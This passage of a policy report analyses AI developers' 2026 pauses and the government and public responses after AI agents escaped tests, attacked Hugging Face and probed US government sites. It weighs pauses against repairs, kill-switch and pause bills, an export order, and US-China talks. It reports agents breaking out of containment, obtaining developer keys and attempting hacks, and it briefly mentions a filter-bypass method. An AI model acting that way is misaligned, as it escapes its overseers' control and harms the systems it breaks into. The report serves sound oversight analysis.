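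However, the restart conditions suggest that most of the pauses were for repairs. OpenAI set the conditions for its own restarts and judged whether it had met them, and Anthropic did the same with its training environments. Neither needed an outside body's approval. Work resumed within weeks, as soon as the new controls were ready, and some resumed earlier under temporary limits.

The most telling pause was OpenAI's second, which was three days shorter than the first. The September escape had shown that the repairs made after July were inadequate, which was a reason to wait longer and let outsiders check the new ones. In OpenAI's defence, the second pause stopped more kinds of work, and the incident was much milder, since one model had put questions to a chatbot, whereas in July hundreds had attacked Hugging Face. The short pause may have been proportionate to the incident itself, but it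 was a less convincing response to the discovery that agents could still find several ways out.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's January delay look less like repairs. The problem with Astra was the model's behaviour, and OpenAI gave up the release instead of relying on stronger containment. Three days later, it resumed training other models. A developer that caught a model attempting a takeover might likewise withdraw that model and continue with the next. Anthropic raised its standards before anything had gone wrong with its new model, which is closer to real pacing. But it expected to meet those standards by January, and Amodei still rejects a general pause.

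None of these cases involved a fault that would take a year to understand. If a repair takes only weeks, a company that cares deeply about safety and one that mainly wants to get back to work may pause equally long. They would behave differently if, after two or three months, the cause was still unknown, a rival was about to catch up, and the tests looked good enough to justify restarting. A takeover attempt could easily produce that situation.

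Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the company's August pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or under compulsion, and doesn't require a fixed delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". His point matters most for rivals willing to stop if others did. They couldn't have joined OpenAI's first pause, because it ended before they heard of it, and Anthropic had resumed most of its training by the time it disclosed its own pause. OpenAI's September pause had six days left when the company announced it. But Anthropic announced its January delay at least a month before pretraining was due to begin, which gave competitors time to match it.

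## What governments and the public did after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and when to restart, so any firmer response had to come from governments. By 4 December, 19 weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, but its members had written much stronger bills. The table shows where governments' actions in 2026 fall on the ladder of responses.

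| Response | What governments had done by 4 December | What people had only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | The White House got six companies to promise internal controls and outside audits | Compulsory audits and incident reports |
| Withdraw the model | An American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, before the attack | A clear legal power to block dangerous models |
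| Pause one company's training | Nothing; the companies paused by choice | A power to order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Pause the industry | Nothing | A halt to advanced training until a new department has written safety rules |
| Pass binding law | Some American states passed laws, but Congress didn't | At least five federal bills or drafts |
| Agree limits between states | The United States and China agreed that people must be involved in major military decisions | A treaty banning superintelligence |

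### What was already under way

Some apparent reactions to the break-ins started earlier. Illinois' law on AI audits dates from 6 July, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face, and the European Union's enforcement powers over AI began on a date set in advance. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress on the oversight of frontier developers, grew out of a June draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

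The AI Kill Switch Act followed the attack much more closely. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their largest systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. Over three months the fine would total about $1.8 billion at most, or 2% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, so it might not be enough on its own to stop a developer that expected to lose its lead.

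The bill might not have applied to the July attack. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast. The attack began inside a test, and most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased model. The bill would not cover a takeover attempt by a model that its developer used only in-house.

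Changes in the bills' content are better evidence that the break-ins had an effect than the bills' dates are. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI rules for three years. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would override only the weaker state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was also expanding incident reporting and adding audits of AI systems that help build their successors. An election took place between the two versions, so the changes can't be attributed to the break-ins alone.

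A new group of more than two dozen House members from both parties is more directly connected to the incidents. When an AI system malfunctions, the group plans to find out why and advise Congress on what to do. The Federal Trade Commission, the Senate and Australia also opened inquiries, and the European Union requested information. An inquiry doesn't limit what a company may train, but it can produce evidence for later rules.

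### Nineteen days without Fable

The clearest example of a government stopping a model also came before the attack. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios headline he cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

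The government's evidence was a demonstrated method of getting past the filters. The government didn't publish the order or disclose a specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

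Officials loosened the restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. To restore access, the company therefore mostly had to fix the problem, though this was fairly demanding because the fix had to satisfy someone outside the company.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. It delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 until about 9 July at the government's request, though it protested. Officials had no order to enforce and relied on voluntary agreements under which developers give the government early access to new models. Within days of the release, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI was running in its own tests joined the attack on Hugging Face. The delay had applied only to customer access, so it couldn't prevent what a model did inside the company.

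These cases show that a government can get a model off the market within hours, on fairly thin public evidence. But an export-control order would be a weaker response to a caught takeover attempt, because it only keeps foreigners away from the model. American staff could keep using it to write code for its successor, which might be the most dangerous use. Officials would also have to improvise again, because Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week before the Anthropic order, states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models and doesn't settle who may halt one.

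Other countries have similar gaps. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again. Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of them, nobody had stopped the system. Among incidents involving AI agents, the usual obstacle was a lack of technical means to stop them rather than a lack of authority. The percentages are rough because language models did the classification, but they suggest that a law granting the power to stop an agent won't be enough if nobody can find all its copies.

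### "Putting on brakes"

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. They had found developer keys at the Department of Education and reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agents apparently obtained only public information, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

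President Trump responded that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He cited rivalry with China, saying that people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Earlier that week he had told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

A large American lead is an odd reason to refuse a short pause, since a country that is far ahead risks less by pausing than one that is barely ahead. Trump's argument makes more sense if he thinks every month of lead is valuable, or that a pause would be hard to end. He also thinks fears about AI are overblown, so he would have little reason to slow down even without a rival.

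On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan that keeps the United States on a self-regulatory path, with independent audits and stronger internal controls. A few days later, Trump formed a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

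The Accord got its timetable on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announces how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

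The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This describes the summer's break-ins so closely that they very probably influenced the wording. The Accord is still a form of patching. It could make escapes rarer, but the deadline for hiring an auditor is more than five months after OpenAI's disclosure, and because the Accord is voluntary, nobody can force a company to act on the auditor's findings.

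### Bills to pause or block

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the government to stop advanced training first and write the rules afterwards. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that it generally applies to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. That threshold would easily cover today's frontier training runs. With chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second, a developer would reach it in about a month using 10,000 chips, or in about three days using 100,000, which is fewer than OpenAI used to train Astra.

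Companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they hadn't already released, until the department had a full staff and had established the required safety rules. The pause could last much longer than supporters expect, as pauses in virus research did when they depended on rules that hadn't been written yet. A strict ban on modifying models could also keep a developer from retraining one that had started to misbehave.

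The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses people in most cognitive fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or modifying their own functions. Current models can deceive people in tests, so the scope of this second ban would depend largely on how the department interpreted it. Some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the industry.

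Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. But the Associated Press's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and both versions went to committees. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, preferred a "more measured approach".

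Three bills from late November and early December are closer to that. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone test advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government staff inside the companies | Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |
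| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the bills with a Republican co-sponsor, and the only one that deals directly with the pace of AI development. It would let officials require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or on what goes into training, and to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Their main objection is that most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow more than twentyfold by then. But the power to issue emergency halting orders, which officials would most need after a caught attempt, would take effect almost immediately.

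### A new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This makes a law more likely, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes.

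They also have to agree among themselves. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on the core of a bill. Lawmakers hadn't decided whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needs a new committee on AI. To protect their own authority, some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

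Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework from March. The framework called on Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. A law built around those aims might pass more easily, but it could fail to cover frontier training.

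Lieu hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the new Congress begins. The current Congress's record isn't promising. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

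States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before the election. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. California matters more than most states because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

### What the public wanted

In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". The poll came after the attack on Hugging Face, but a single poll can't show how much the attack affected opinion. People can also think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schools or electricity bills, and they may not want the government to stop anyone from training AI.

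The exit polls have a similar problem. More than half of the voters in an NBC poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That majority could include both people who oppose a data centre near their home and people who fear a takeover. A poll commissioned by the news site Transformer is more relevant because it found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

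Trump apparently thought AI was unpopular partly because of its name. He complained that the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, and ordered federal agencies to call it "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the order as part of an attempt to improve the technology's image.

In the week of the AP report, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. He expects support for unrestricted development to "break dramatically" once it starts to weaken.

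Pressure also came from inside the industry. AI employees published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and it eventually had 1,293 signatures. Because it came so soon after the disclosure and from people who know the technology, it is better evidence of a reaction to the attack than the polls are.

A different scandal soon competed for Congress's attention. A chip company's chief executive admitted to an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and lawmakers spent much of early December questioning him about chips that may have reached China. The scandal could have ended the chance to pass AI safety policy, but a news agency reported that the hearings increased the sense of urgency, and one senator cited the executive as proof that technology companies can't police themselves.

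### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into American companies and an Australian government data portal, so an incident involving Chinese systems was easy to imagine.

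In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said a hotline could help if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, because the first country would have to convince the second that this wasn't a deliberate attack. But Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer the calls. Like the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, this one could make the AI race safer without slowing it.

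Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without a person involved. He said this had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and that American companies have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A scare speeds up a race when governments believe this, because they see the rival's AI as the main danger.

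In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders want regulations. Perhaps he meant rules each country would set for itself.

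Rivalry with China was therefore a stated reason for not going further, but it can't have been the only one. Sanders and Casar's bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards an international ban on superintelligence, which partly answers the objection that a pause at home is pointless without one abroad. Trump had already dismissed such efforts as a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Someone who feared only a Chinese lead would want to find out whether China would accept a limit that inspectors could check. Xi's appeal doesn't show that it would, because China can support human control in general without giving anything up.

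*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that even Amodei considers the stronger kinds of global agreement unlikely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Trump is more willing to talk to China because he is confident in the American lead, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Meanwhile, the United States tightened restrictions on China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. These measures could make an American pause less risky by protecting the US lead. They could also encourage China to catch up by building its own chips, which Bessent says it is already trying to do.

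Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A working incident channel would be useful, but limiting the race would require something neither country has yet offered, such as letting the other's inspectors check how much computing power its own developers are using.
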